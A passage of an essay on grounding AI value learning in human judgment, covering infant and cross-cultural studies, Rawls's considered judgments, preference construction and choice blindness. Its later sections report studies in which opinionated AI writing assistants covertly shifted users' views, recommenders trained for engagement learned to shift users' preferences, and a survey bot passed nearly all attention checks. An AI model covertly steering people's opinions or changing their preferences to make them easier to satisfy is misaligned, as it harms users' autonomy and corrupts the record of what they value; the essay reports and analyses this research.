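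Hamlin took part in the replication. In a later paper, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) acknowledge the failed replications but argue that the preference for helpers is robust across the literature as a whole, which includes many kinds of puppet, story and measure. They cite two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of earlier experiments. One dates from 2018, so it cannot have included the ManyBabies result. Meta-analyses can also exaggerate an effect if researchers tend to leave disappointing results unpublished, whereas the ManyBabies team committed to its methods in advance and published what it found.

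Woo and colleagues also ran a new experiment over video calls, using a story that had produced larger effects than the box. A bear drops its ball, and one rabbit always rolls it back while another always runs off with it. Twenty-four infants aged 11 months saw each rabbit act four times. The two rabbits then appeared side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" On average the infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. The effect size was 0.98, meaning the average preference was about as large as the typical variation between infants.

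This is good evidence that 11-month-olds respond to something about the two rabbits. It doesn't contradict the ManyBabies result, because the story was different and the infants looked at a character instead of reaching for one. Eleven-month-olds have also begun to learn language. Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley reported in 2012 that infants already understand some common nouns at 6 to 9 months.

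The response was fragile too. In a second experiment with 48 infants, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then the opposite way once, while the other was always kind or always unkind. Only 27 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more often, and the preference was reliable in just one of the two main analyses. The infants also did not look reliably longer when a rabbit changed its behaviour, so some may not have noticed the change. In a third experiment, where the exception came first, the infants showed no sign of a preference, whereas an adult who values kindness can recognise a kind person despite one unkind act.

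### Five-day-old infants

The youngest participants so far were five days old. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed them two looping videos side by side, for two periods of up to a minute. The videos contained only grey balls. In the first experiment, one ball approached another on one side of the screen and avoided it on the other. In the second, a ball on a slope made two short attempts to move up, and another ball then pushed it to the top or the bottom. Both experiments had a control group, for whom the ball being approached, avoided or pushed never moved by itself and so was merely an object. A third experiment repeated the helping and hindering videos with new infants. It had no control group, because the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns.

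| What the newborns saw | Average time on approach or helping | Average time on avoidance or hindering | Looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with an inert object | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with an inert object | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

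Geraci and colleagues give effect sizes of 0.88, 1.53 and 1.31 for the three experiments. The differences seem to come from the formula rather than from newborns finding helping much more attractive than approach. If one divides the average preference by how much it varied between infants, as Woo and colleagues did, all three effect sizes are between 0.8 and 0.9. These are still large, but an experiment with 18 infants can detect only large effects, so when it does detect one, its estimate will tend to be too high.

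Five-day-old infants have had very little time to learn that helping is good, so the result is the best evidence yet for an unlearned response to how others behave. What they are responding to is less clear. In the helping video, both balls try to go up, whereas in the hindering video one tries to go up and the other pushes it down, so newborns might prefer to watch things that move the same way. The control group doesn't rule this out, because making the first ball inert removes both the attempt to climb and the matching movement. Geraci and colleagues mention that older infants may favour characters who match others' actions or adopt their goals, without judging anything to be right. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that infants treat helping as a sign that the helper is attached to the particular character it helps,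 rather than generally kind.

Looking is also an ambiguous measure. Psychologists often interpret longer looking as surprise in infants. Woo and colleagues interpreted it as surprise while the rabbits were acting, and as liking when the rabbits appeared together afterwards. Both interpretations are reasonable in context, but the newborns were watching the events themselves, and may have found helping pleasant or just more interesting.

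### People with little or no language

Infants differ from adults in much more than language, so it would help to study adults who never learned a language. Some deaf people, called homesigners, grow up among hearing relatives without exposure to a sign language and communicate with gestures they devised at home. They share much of their household's way of living but not its language, so studying them helps separate the influence of language from that of culture.

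Most of the relevant research concerns false beliefs. Suppose the householder gives the traveller water without knowing that somebody has poisoned the well. To see that he meant no harm, Amina has to understand that he falsely believed the water was safe. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding in the Absence of Linguistic Input* (Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola, 2017) reports that a handful of adult homesigners in Nicaragua failed tasks of this kind, despite decades of watching and dealing with other people.

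Nicaragua also has a young sign language, which emerged after schools began bringing deaf children together in the late 1970s. The first pupils grew up with a rudimentary version, and later pupils learned a richer one from them. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared fewer than twenty signers from the two groups, using a picture task that required few words. The older signers had more life experience but used few signs for mental states and did worse on the task. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

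These are small studies of people with unusual lives, and homesigners miss out on schooling and gossip as well as grammar. Even so, the studies support the acquisition claim for any value that depends on excusing honest mistakes, because a person who can't tell that the householder was mistaken can't blame him less because of it. The studies don't show that a homesigner would be indifferent to the traveller's suffering, since a person can see that a man is ill without working out what anyone else believes.

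A stroke can cause aphasia so severe that an adult can barely produce or understand sentences. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with such aphasia who could still work out causes and recognise when someone would hold a false belief. In 2005, Varley and colleagues reported that three men with severe aphasia could do arithmetic that depends on order, such as telling 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, although they could not reliably tell from a sentence who had done what to whom. Evelina Fedorenko and Varley reviewed such cases in *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing* (2016), along with brain scans in which language areas are largely inactive during arithmetic and reasoning about other minds.

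These men had used language for decades before their strokes. Their abilities could have come from years of conversation, so the cases are no evidence against the acquisition claim. But they bear on one version of the constitution claim, which says that having a thought or a value partly consists in being able to put it into words. If values, like arithmetic, can survive the loss of language, a man could lose the word "cruel" and still care about cruelty. The cases don't bear on the version based on a shared way of living, because such a man still lives among people who receive guests and condemn misers, and on that version their practices help make his attitude what it is.

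None of these studies asked anyone for a moral judgment. The closest thing to direct testimony is the recollections of Theophilus d'Estrella, which William James published in 1892. D'Estrella, a deaf teacher, remembered having moral thoughts, including scruples about stealing, before he learned any conventional language. James concluded that abstract moral thinking could come before the means of expressing it. In section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considered a similar memory, which James had also cited, and asked how the man could be sure that his words correctly translated his earlier, wordless thought. The same doubt applies to d'Estrella, who may have felt uneasy about a stolen coin as a boy and learned only later to call this a scruple.

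A better test would ask people with aphasia and homesigners to sort pictures into groups. The pictures would show householders refusing to give water out of spite, because the well is poisoned, or because their own children are thirsty. If people with aphasia sorted them as their neighbours do, their moral distinctions would have survived without language. The homesigners' sorting would show which distinctions people can make without ever having had a language.

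### Moral judgment across societies

Comparing societies is another way to look for a baseline. A response found everywhere doesn't depend on any one society's culture, but it might still be cultural, since different societies can find the same solution to the same problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that hunters everywhere throw spears sharp end first, and nobody supposes this habit is genetically inherited.

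People can agree on the direction of a judgment but not on its strength. Everyone might think that an accidental harm is no worse than a deliberate one, but some might forgive the accident while others hardly distinguish between the two. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) found this kind of disagreement in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*. They told stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale communities of foragers, herders or farmers and two of them Western. The stories were about theft, violence, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo, and the researchers varied whether the person acted deliberately.

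Intentions affected moral judgments in every society studied, but they made a large difference in Los Angeles and very little on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The effect also depended on the act. Among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia, people tended to judge poisoning the water supply extremely bad whether or not it was an accident. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the importance Westerners give to intentions may be a fairly recent product of culture. People on Yasawa may instead notice intentions but think it improper to speculate about them, as is common in parts of the Pacific. That custom would still affect what a value learner could find out by asking them.

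Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found more agreement in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. They used three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the first, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the man. In the third, the bystander has to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. On average, about 81% of people in a country accepted the first sacrifice, 72% the second and 51% the third, and the order was the same in every country.

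Acceptance rates varied widely. People were less willing to accept a sacrifice in countries where it is hard to leave relationships and form new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that refusing to sacrifice anyone shows others that you can be trusted. If so, some of the variation may reflect the social consequences of looking ruthless rather than how much people value lives. The participants were volunteers on a website, and probably more alike than the populations of their countries. They answered in ten languages, which matters because people sometimes judge such dilemmas differently in a foreign language.

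Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated a related experiment with 27,502 people in 45 countries and found a similar pattern. In Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, people were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force. In the West, force mattered more when the killing was intended as a means of saving the others, but the evidence for this was inconclusive elsewhere.

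The broadest agreement comes from ethnographic records. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, draws on accounts of 60 societies to study moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. People regarded the behaviour as good in 961 of the 962 cases found. But a learner who knew that all seven kinds of cooperation are good would still not know what the householder should do for the traveller. Respecting possession favours the householder, and dividing disputed resources favours the traveller only if his thirst gives him some claim to the water. As a stranger, he is neither a relative nor someone to whom the householder owes a favour.

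Research with children suggests where some of the differences in strength begin. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake et al., 2015) reports an experiment with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, which left both with nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner. Only in three did older children also reject divisions that gave them more. A dislike of getting less may therefore need little teaching. But Amina, who isn't thirsty, objects to someone else getting less, and the experiment provides no evidence that children everywhere come to share that concern.

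### Evolved responses and learned values

The proposal to ground value learning in evolutionary psychology fits these results fairly well. Under the proposal, people's shared adaptations should produce a partial ranking, and the common order of the trolley cases looks like part of it. Defenders of the proposal can also explain some differences between societies as effects of a single adaptation that responds to circumstances. For example, everyone might be disposed to give more weight to social cohesion if they grow up in a dangerous society, and more weight to individual freedom if they grow up in a safe one.

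This makes the proposal harder to refute, since almost any difference could come from a shared tendency that depends on upbringing. It also faces the objection that evolution may have given people concern for their own group and suspicion of everyone else, while the idea that all human beings matter equally came late and is far from universal. One reply is that, in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, we should count the whole species as our group. That may be good advice, but we can't find it by studying our adaptations. Someone has to decide that the concern should expand and the suspicion should not, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

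On the opposing view, human values are mainly socially constructed. The brain's innate rewards are strong when someone is hungry or cold but give little guidance once basic needs are met. People fill the gap with concepts such as justice or hospitality, which they learn largely from language. These concepts consist of associations with other concepts and with good or bad feelings. The resulting values are only loosely tied to the innate drives and can guide behaviour without them. The view is openly speculative, and combines a claim about how people acquire values with a suggestion about how the brain stores them.

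This account fits Barrett and colleagues' results, because people who grow up with different stories about accidents would learn different associations. It also fits the findings on newborns, because it allows for innate drives. Aphasia could be harder to explain. If values are linguistic, losing language should damage them, but the men in Varley's studies kept abilities that also seem to owe a lot to language. Perhaps the associations connect concepts, not words, and so survive the loss of words. This would be a reasonable amendment, but "linguistic" would then describe where values come from more than what they are.

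The two views may disagree more about what to call a value than about the evidence. De Font-Reaulx's definition requires that a person would judge an outcome in a certain way on encountering it. A newborn who watches one pair of grey balls for longer hasn't clearly judged anything. Reaching for the helper is closer to a judgment because it is at least a choice, but ManyBabies measured reaching and found no preference. On present evidence, the infant's response is better described as an ingredient of a value than as a value. It could become part of a concern about cruelty, hospitality or fairness, perhaps depending on what the child learns.

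An ingredient of human values could still be useful to a value learner. If infants are drawn to helpers before anyone has taught them to be, it is hard to believe that people secretly want each other to suffer and always act against their own wishes. This inference also assumes that infants reach for what they like. Looking and reaching are behaviour, and an anti-rational infant would reach for the puppet it liked least. But the assumption is modest, and people from very different cultures would probably accept it. With it, a learner could conclude that Amina is on the traveller's side, but not whether she minds the householder's cruelty or his failure as a host, or how much of her own water she would give up.

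## When a judgment counts as unforced

The obvious way to find out how much of her own water Amina would give up is to ask her. Her answer helps a value learner only if it is unforced, meaning that it does not come from pressure, manipulation or the framing of the question. If people can give unforced answers, a learner might use them as its baseline and do without evidence from infancy.

### Rawls's considered judgments

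The political philosopher John Rawls drew up the best-known list of things that can spoil a moral judgment. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted to test moral principles against judgments that sensible people already make, so he had to say which judgments were fit for the purpose. He called them "considered" judgments and set seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
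2. She does not stand to gain from her decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and not a hypothetical.
4. She has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
5. She feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way.
7. She does not reach her judgment by consciously applying ethical principles.

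Rawls defines a competent judge as someone of normal intelligence who knows the relevant facts, keeps an open mind and can imagine other people's interests.

The first two conditions deal with pressure. If the householder is Amina's landlord, we learn little from her silence about his conduct, and if she sells water herself, we should be wary of her praise for him. The seventh prevents circularity, since one can't test a principle with judgments that people reached by applying it. This condition is looser than the similar-sounding definition of an intuition, because Rawls allows a long inquiry beforehand and even the use of a common-sense rule such as keeping promises.

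The sixth condition suits Rawls's purpose better than a value learner's. Rawls was looking for principles that deserve acceptance, and he thought it unreasonable to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree. Under this condition, if competent judges in the next valley think a householder may turn strangers away, Amina's recoil at the idea no longer counts as a considered judgment, however strong it is. A learner trying to find out what Amina values would still have to take her recoil into account.

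Rawls later shortened the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), considered judgments come from people with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly, and that we may discard judgments made with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that hesitation is no reason to dismiss a judgment before reflection has begun. Amina's vague unease about the family with nine wells could be the first sign of a concern for fairness, and a learner that kept only her confident answers would miss it.

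None of these conditions covers the wording of a question. Rawls was thinking of disputes that arise in daily life, where the judge isn't answering a questionnaire. A learner that asks questions needs a further condition, that Amina would have given the same answer if asked in any other fair way. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a "value-free reflection" that also excludes evaluative language and the prestige of whoever supplies the facts.

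### Free of pressure but not of language

Suppose Amina meets every condition. She owes the householder nothing, has heard his side and feels sure. She says he treated a guest badly. Nobody forced this judgment on her, but she could not have made it without the concept of a guest, which she learned from her aunt.

Rawls says in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* that it makes no difference to his method whether considered judgments have psychological or sociological causes, so a judgment that Amina's upbringing explains completely can still qualify. He also requires that people can state the resulting principles in ordinary language and that an average competent person can grasp them. His procedure therefore starts and finishes within a language, so considered judgments cannot supply a baseline prior to language and culture, and he never claimed they could.

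"Unforced" should mean only that nothing interfered with a particular judgment. "Unmediated" should be kept for the much stronger claim that language, culture and the questioner played no part in it. Upbringing may itself be a kind of pressure, since the aunt scolded Amina for ignoring visitors. But if everything that shaped a judgment counts as forcing it, no adult has ever made an unforced judgment, and the word no longer distinguishes what a witness says freely from what a hostage says under threat.

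Experiments on bilingual people show how much language can affect a judgment when nobody is applying pressure. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) gave trolley dilemmas to 725 people who spoke Spanish natively and English as a foreign language, or the reverse, and randomly assigned each person to read in one of the two languages. In the footbridge case, 18% of those reading in their native language said they would push a man off the bridge to save five others, compared with 44% of those reading in the foreign one. When they could instead divert the trolley with a switch, the figures were 81% and 80%. Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation, because if the foreign-language readers had often answered at random, their figure for the switch should have moved towards 50% too.

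Circi and colleagues (2021) and Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022) pooled later experiments in meta-analyses and found that the foreign-language effect exists on average but is considerably smaller than in this experiment. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) tested whether people using a foreign language think more or feel less. Across six experiments, they found that it weakened people's aversion to doing harm but did not strengthen their concern for saving more lives.

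One could argue that the native-language answer is the true one, because a foreign language blunts the feelings that make up the person's values, or that the foreign-language answer is truer, because childhood scoldings influence it less. Both answers are unforced, so the absence of pressure doesn't show which is right. A learner that interviewed Amina in her second language might conclude that she cares less about harming people than her neighbours would say she does.

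### Questions that help to make the answer

Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that people often construct their preferences as they answer questions about them. Much of his evidence comes from choices between bets. One bet gives 29 chances in 36 of winning $2, and another gives 7 chances in 36 of winning $9. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second when asked to price both. In an experiment Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on their chances.

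Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add other examples, such as people favouring a medical treatment when told how many patients survive but not when told how many die. They conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms.

Even an irrelevant number can affect the price people put on something. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products worth about $70 on average. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then asked them to name the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. In another experiment, people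 said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

Later researchers have found weaker effects, so the size of the effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found little sign of anchoring on ordinary goods, and Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and got a smaller difference that was not statistically reliable. The pattern still suggests that people may have firm views about which of two things matters more but only a loose idea of how much either matters, and a value learner should check for this. Amina might always give more water to a sick child than to a merchant, but the number of cups she gives might depend on the first number anyone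 mentioned.

The order of questions can also matter. Stuart Armstrong, in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, cites a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States. The figure rose to 73% when the survey first asked whether American journalists should be able to do the same in the Soviet Union. Armstrong thinks that most respondents held soft versions of both press freedom and nationalism, and that the first question brought one of them to mind. It would be odd to call either answer a mistake. People who had just supported access for American journalists may have noticed that fairness required the same for communist journalists.

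### Arguing for the opposite

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and their colleagues have changed people's answers after people gave them. In their first well-known experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

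Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a nine-point scale of agreement. About half the participants rated general principles and the rest rated current controversies. A slip of paper on the first page hid reversed versions of some statements. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, leaving the reversed statements beside their original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of them to reversed statements.

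Participants noticed only 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only later that something had felt wrong, and 69% missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of what participants said, and 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once so clearly that all three raters agreed. Participants missed fewer reversals when their opinions were stronger, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than the others.

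The experimenter summed up each altered answer with a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", and some participants may have gone along with it to avoid seeming careless. Hall and colleagues reply that anyone can say they misread a form, and that the final interview gave people every incentive to claim they had noticed. Their reply is good, but there is a stronger objection. The statements were long and abstract, and a thoughtful person can see reasons on both sides of most of them, so being able to defend mass surveillance for a minute doesn't show that someone had no view about it.

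Hall and colleagues also doubt that moral gut feelings were guiding the participants, since a reversed statement should then have felt wrong. That may be true of sentences on a form, but Amina's recoil was a response to a visibly thirsty man, and nobody has shown that reversing a written statement could convince her she had approved of the refusal.

### No value, or a value badly measured

In these experiments, the person may have had a value that the question measured badly, or she may have had no value on the matter until the question prompted one. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the difference with baseball umpires. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, while another says they are nothing until he calls them.

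The readings make different predictions. If Amina already has a value, better methods should bring her answers closer together, and when she sees that she has contradicted herself, she should be able to say which answer was the mistake. If she has no value yet, her answers will keep varying with the method, and she may not know which to withdraw. The bets look more like the second case. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected that the reversals came from careless answers, but the reversals persisted when they paid people according to their choices.

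The moral survey gives mixed evidence. Hall and colleagues consider treating every attitude that a trick can reverse as unreal, but this would imply that half of Sweden had no view on the most prominent moral controversies of the day. They also consider attributing the reversals to the rating scale, but participants often argued convincingly for the reversed view. However, most people who noticed a reversal at once moved their rating to the exact opposite point, so they at least remembered where they had stood. Among the participants who discussed current controversies, the politically active were especially good at noticing, as one would expect if attitudes become more definite with use. Similarly, Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

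The most plausible view is that people's values are often less precise than the questions they are asked. Amina may already want to help the traveller, and prefer giving water to a sick child over giving it to a merchant, without valuing any particular number of cups. A learner that required a number from her would get one and then treat it as a fact about her.

De Font-Reaulx defines a value as how the person would judge an outcome on encountering it. This definition has the same problem, because it leaves open how she encounters the outcome. If Amina would say "five cups" after hearing the number eight and "three cups" after hearing the number two, she has both dispositions, so the same outcome has two values under the definition. Someone has to choose a standard way of encountering outcomes, and that choice is again a normative assumption.

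### Asking Amina as little as possible

Armstrong has proposed a method for eliciting preferences while disturbing them as little as possible. He observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Amina isn't thinking about hospitality while she mends a shoe, although she could answer a question about it at once. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he defines a hypothetical as a short event, such as a friend's question or something on television, that would make a person picture a situation and judge it, even silently. The learner has to estimate the judgment that each of a vast number of such events would prompt.

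Each hypothetical question must be the first in a short period, such as a week, so that no earlier answer can influence the response. The learner therefore imagines many versions of the same week, each beginning with the same undisturbed Amina and containing just one question. The table gives invented results for a day on which she has drawn ten cups of water.

| The only question of the week | Cups she would give |
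|---|---|
| How many cups would you give a thirsty traveller? | 4 |
| How many cups would you give a thirsty guest? | 7 |
| How much of your family's water should a stranger get? | 2 |
| The first question again, when she is thirsty herself | 1 |

The average is 3.5 cups, but the pattern in her answers is more informative. The word "guest" nearly doubles her answer, which suggests that she cares about hospitality as well as thirst. Armstrong (2019) describes a similar case in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, where someone's price for a toy-sized violin varies with the time of day and goes up when the seller accurately calls it handmade. To settle on a price, the learner must decide whether the person's love of handmade things is genuine or a passing reaction, and which time of day best reflects the person's real values. Armstrong would consult the person's preferences about their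 own preferences. Amina, for example, might say that she doesn't want her thirst to make her mean, and the learner could then give less weight to the last row.

Ordinary hypotheticals concern things the person already has views about. A one-step hypothetical presents her with something new, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a surviving tribe. Armstrong calls this a first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, because it asks what she would think about a new problem without making her any cleverer. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal a hidden preference or force people to make one up, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict each other more than answers to familiar questions do, but not to be random.

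In practice, a learner cannot rerun the week, and Armstrong thinks it could ask at most one or two questions before the person's attitude changed. It would have to infer the rest from a model of her brain or from patterns in how she values other things, and either approach would require assumptions about how she thinks.

A commenter on the violin example objected that people usually think longer reflection improves an opinion, so the first answer may be the tainted one. Armstrong wants a reaction as close as possible to the person's first one, while Rawls wants a judgment that follows careful inquiry and a fair hearing. If the householder's well is poisoned, Amina's first reaction condemns an innocent man. Telling her about the poison takes one sentence but changes her judgment more than a week of idle conversation would, so the length of an intervention is a poor measure of how much it disturbs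 her judgment.

Even in a perfect version, language would still shape her answers, because every question in the table uses words that carry associations for her and there is no neutral wording to compare them with. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong accepts that making human values precise itself involves value judgments. He asks whether people show their true values when drunk, and notes that whoever decides this will probably be sober. He also warns that if a person's values depend on accidents such as which question came first, a capable AI system could change those values by arranging the accidents.

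### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People already use AI systems that could have this effect without anyone intending it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to support one side. 500 independent judges found that these participants' posts supported that side more, and their answers to a survey afterwards had shifted the same way.

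Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published two more experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions from an AI assistant, each about 24 words long and favouring the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing without it. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided, and the list had a weaker effect.

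The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group's did not. Some participants were warned about the bias before writing and others had it explained straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Most users called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

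Some of this influence may be harmless. A person who learns a good argument for school tests has reason to think better of them, and opinions about fracking depend on facts as well as values. But the group that read the list saw the same arguments and moved less, so writing with the suggestions had an effect beyond the information in them. In its abstract, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributes this partly to people working the assistant's viewpoints into what they wrote. But the roughly 30% of users who never accepted a suggestion also shifted. They might have restated the assistant's ideas in their own words, or been influenced just by reading them. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and nobody measured whether the shift lasted for weeks or months.

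*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one way an opinionated writing assistant could influence people's judgments. The study combines 19 interviews with logs of 1,291 writing sessions, and finds that people using such an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the ones it offers. They still feel in control. This makes it hard to say whether the resulting judgment is unforced. Nobody threatened these writers, they could reject every suggestion, and they endorsed what they wrote. Yet most of them didn't know the assistant had influenced their answers, and knowing did not protect those who did. If "unforced" excludes manipulation, it must also exclude influence that a person neither notices nor can correct for, whether or not anyone intended it.

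People also defer to AI systems openly. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those where it matched. The algorithm was biased, but participants knew only that it had been trained for the task, so it was reasonable to give its answer some weight. The reason to defer to a system about whether a refusal was cruel is less clear.

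### AI answers in the record of human opinion

Using surveys doesn't ensure that a learner avoids this problem, because respondents can use language models even when the survey doesn't provide a writing assistant. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) found that about 34% of participants on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Language models' answers were also more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed. A learner using such data would therefore overestimate how much people agree.

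Some survey respondents may not be people. Sean Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that fills in surveys in the character of an invented person. Across 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. The trials did not measure how many such programs are answering surveys.

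The same thing can happen to the comparisons that developers use for training. Crowd workers have an incentive to finish quickly, and Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on a summarising task had used a language model. Some developers also openly use models instead of people to compare answers.

A model-written answer could still express what the respondent thinks. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers preferred an AI paragraph in 63.0% of 4,503 cases, and in 52.1% of those they said it better reflected their opinion. They may have been right, as Amina was when she found the word "inhospitable". But the choice-blindness experiments show that people will also accept as their own an opinion they had just rejected. A respondent's approval of a paragraph is therefore weak evidence that she held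 the opinion before reading it.

### Comparing people with how they would have been

If an AI system can't avoid influencing people, one could try to measure how much it does. The simplest measure compares a person's preferences before and after she uses the system, but people change anyway. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed comparing her also with how she would have changed without it. In simplified form:

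Influence = Σₜ d(uₜ, uₜ*)

Here uₜ is the person's preferences at time t when she uses the system, uₜ* is what her preferences would have been at that time if she had not used it, and d is the distance between the two. The sum covers the whole period.

Suppose Amina's concern for guests is 4 on a scale of 10. Without an assistant, she would have spent the year helping her aunt with visitors, and her concern would have risen to 6. With the assistant, she stays at home and her concern remains at 4. Comparing her final level with her starting point shows no influence, while comparing it with uₜ* shows a difference of 2.

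Since nobody can observe uₜ*, Carroll and colleagues train a model to predict how users' preferences change, based on records of their clicks. They can then estimate the effects of a recommender (a system that chooses what people see) before releasing it, and penalise it during training for moving people too far from the predicted path. They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up, as nobody can for Amina. Recommenders trained only for long-term engagement learned to shift the users' preferences in ways that made them easier to please, and the penalty reduced this.

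In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful that any such standard will work. They treat a person's reward function as something the system's actions can change, and show that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing it. They then examine eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for when preferences change. One scores outcomes by the preferences the person has at the time, so a system can succeed by making her want whatever is easy to provide. Another uses her initial preferences, which holds her to views she may have outgrown for good reasons. They find that each definition either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be of much use.

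Using the preferences that people would have had without the system also has a drawback. Imagine that without the assistant, Amina would have fallen under the miser's influence and stopped caring about travellers. Instead, she talked his arguments through with the assistant and rejected them. A system that served her counterfactual preferences would now have to treat travellers as the miser does, although Amina objects. The absence of AI influence doesn't make a judgment unforced, because people also manipulate each other. Comparing people's preferences with the ones they would have had without the system might still be useful as a warning sign, and some proposals use this comparison to limit how an AI may change preferences rather than to define what people want.

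### When everyone uses the system

The comparison with uₜ* makes most sense when few people use the system. If Amina is the only person in her village with an assistant, her neighbours show roughly how she would have developed without it. Once most of them have one too, "without the system" could mean either that Amina alone has no assistant or that nobody has one.

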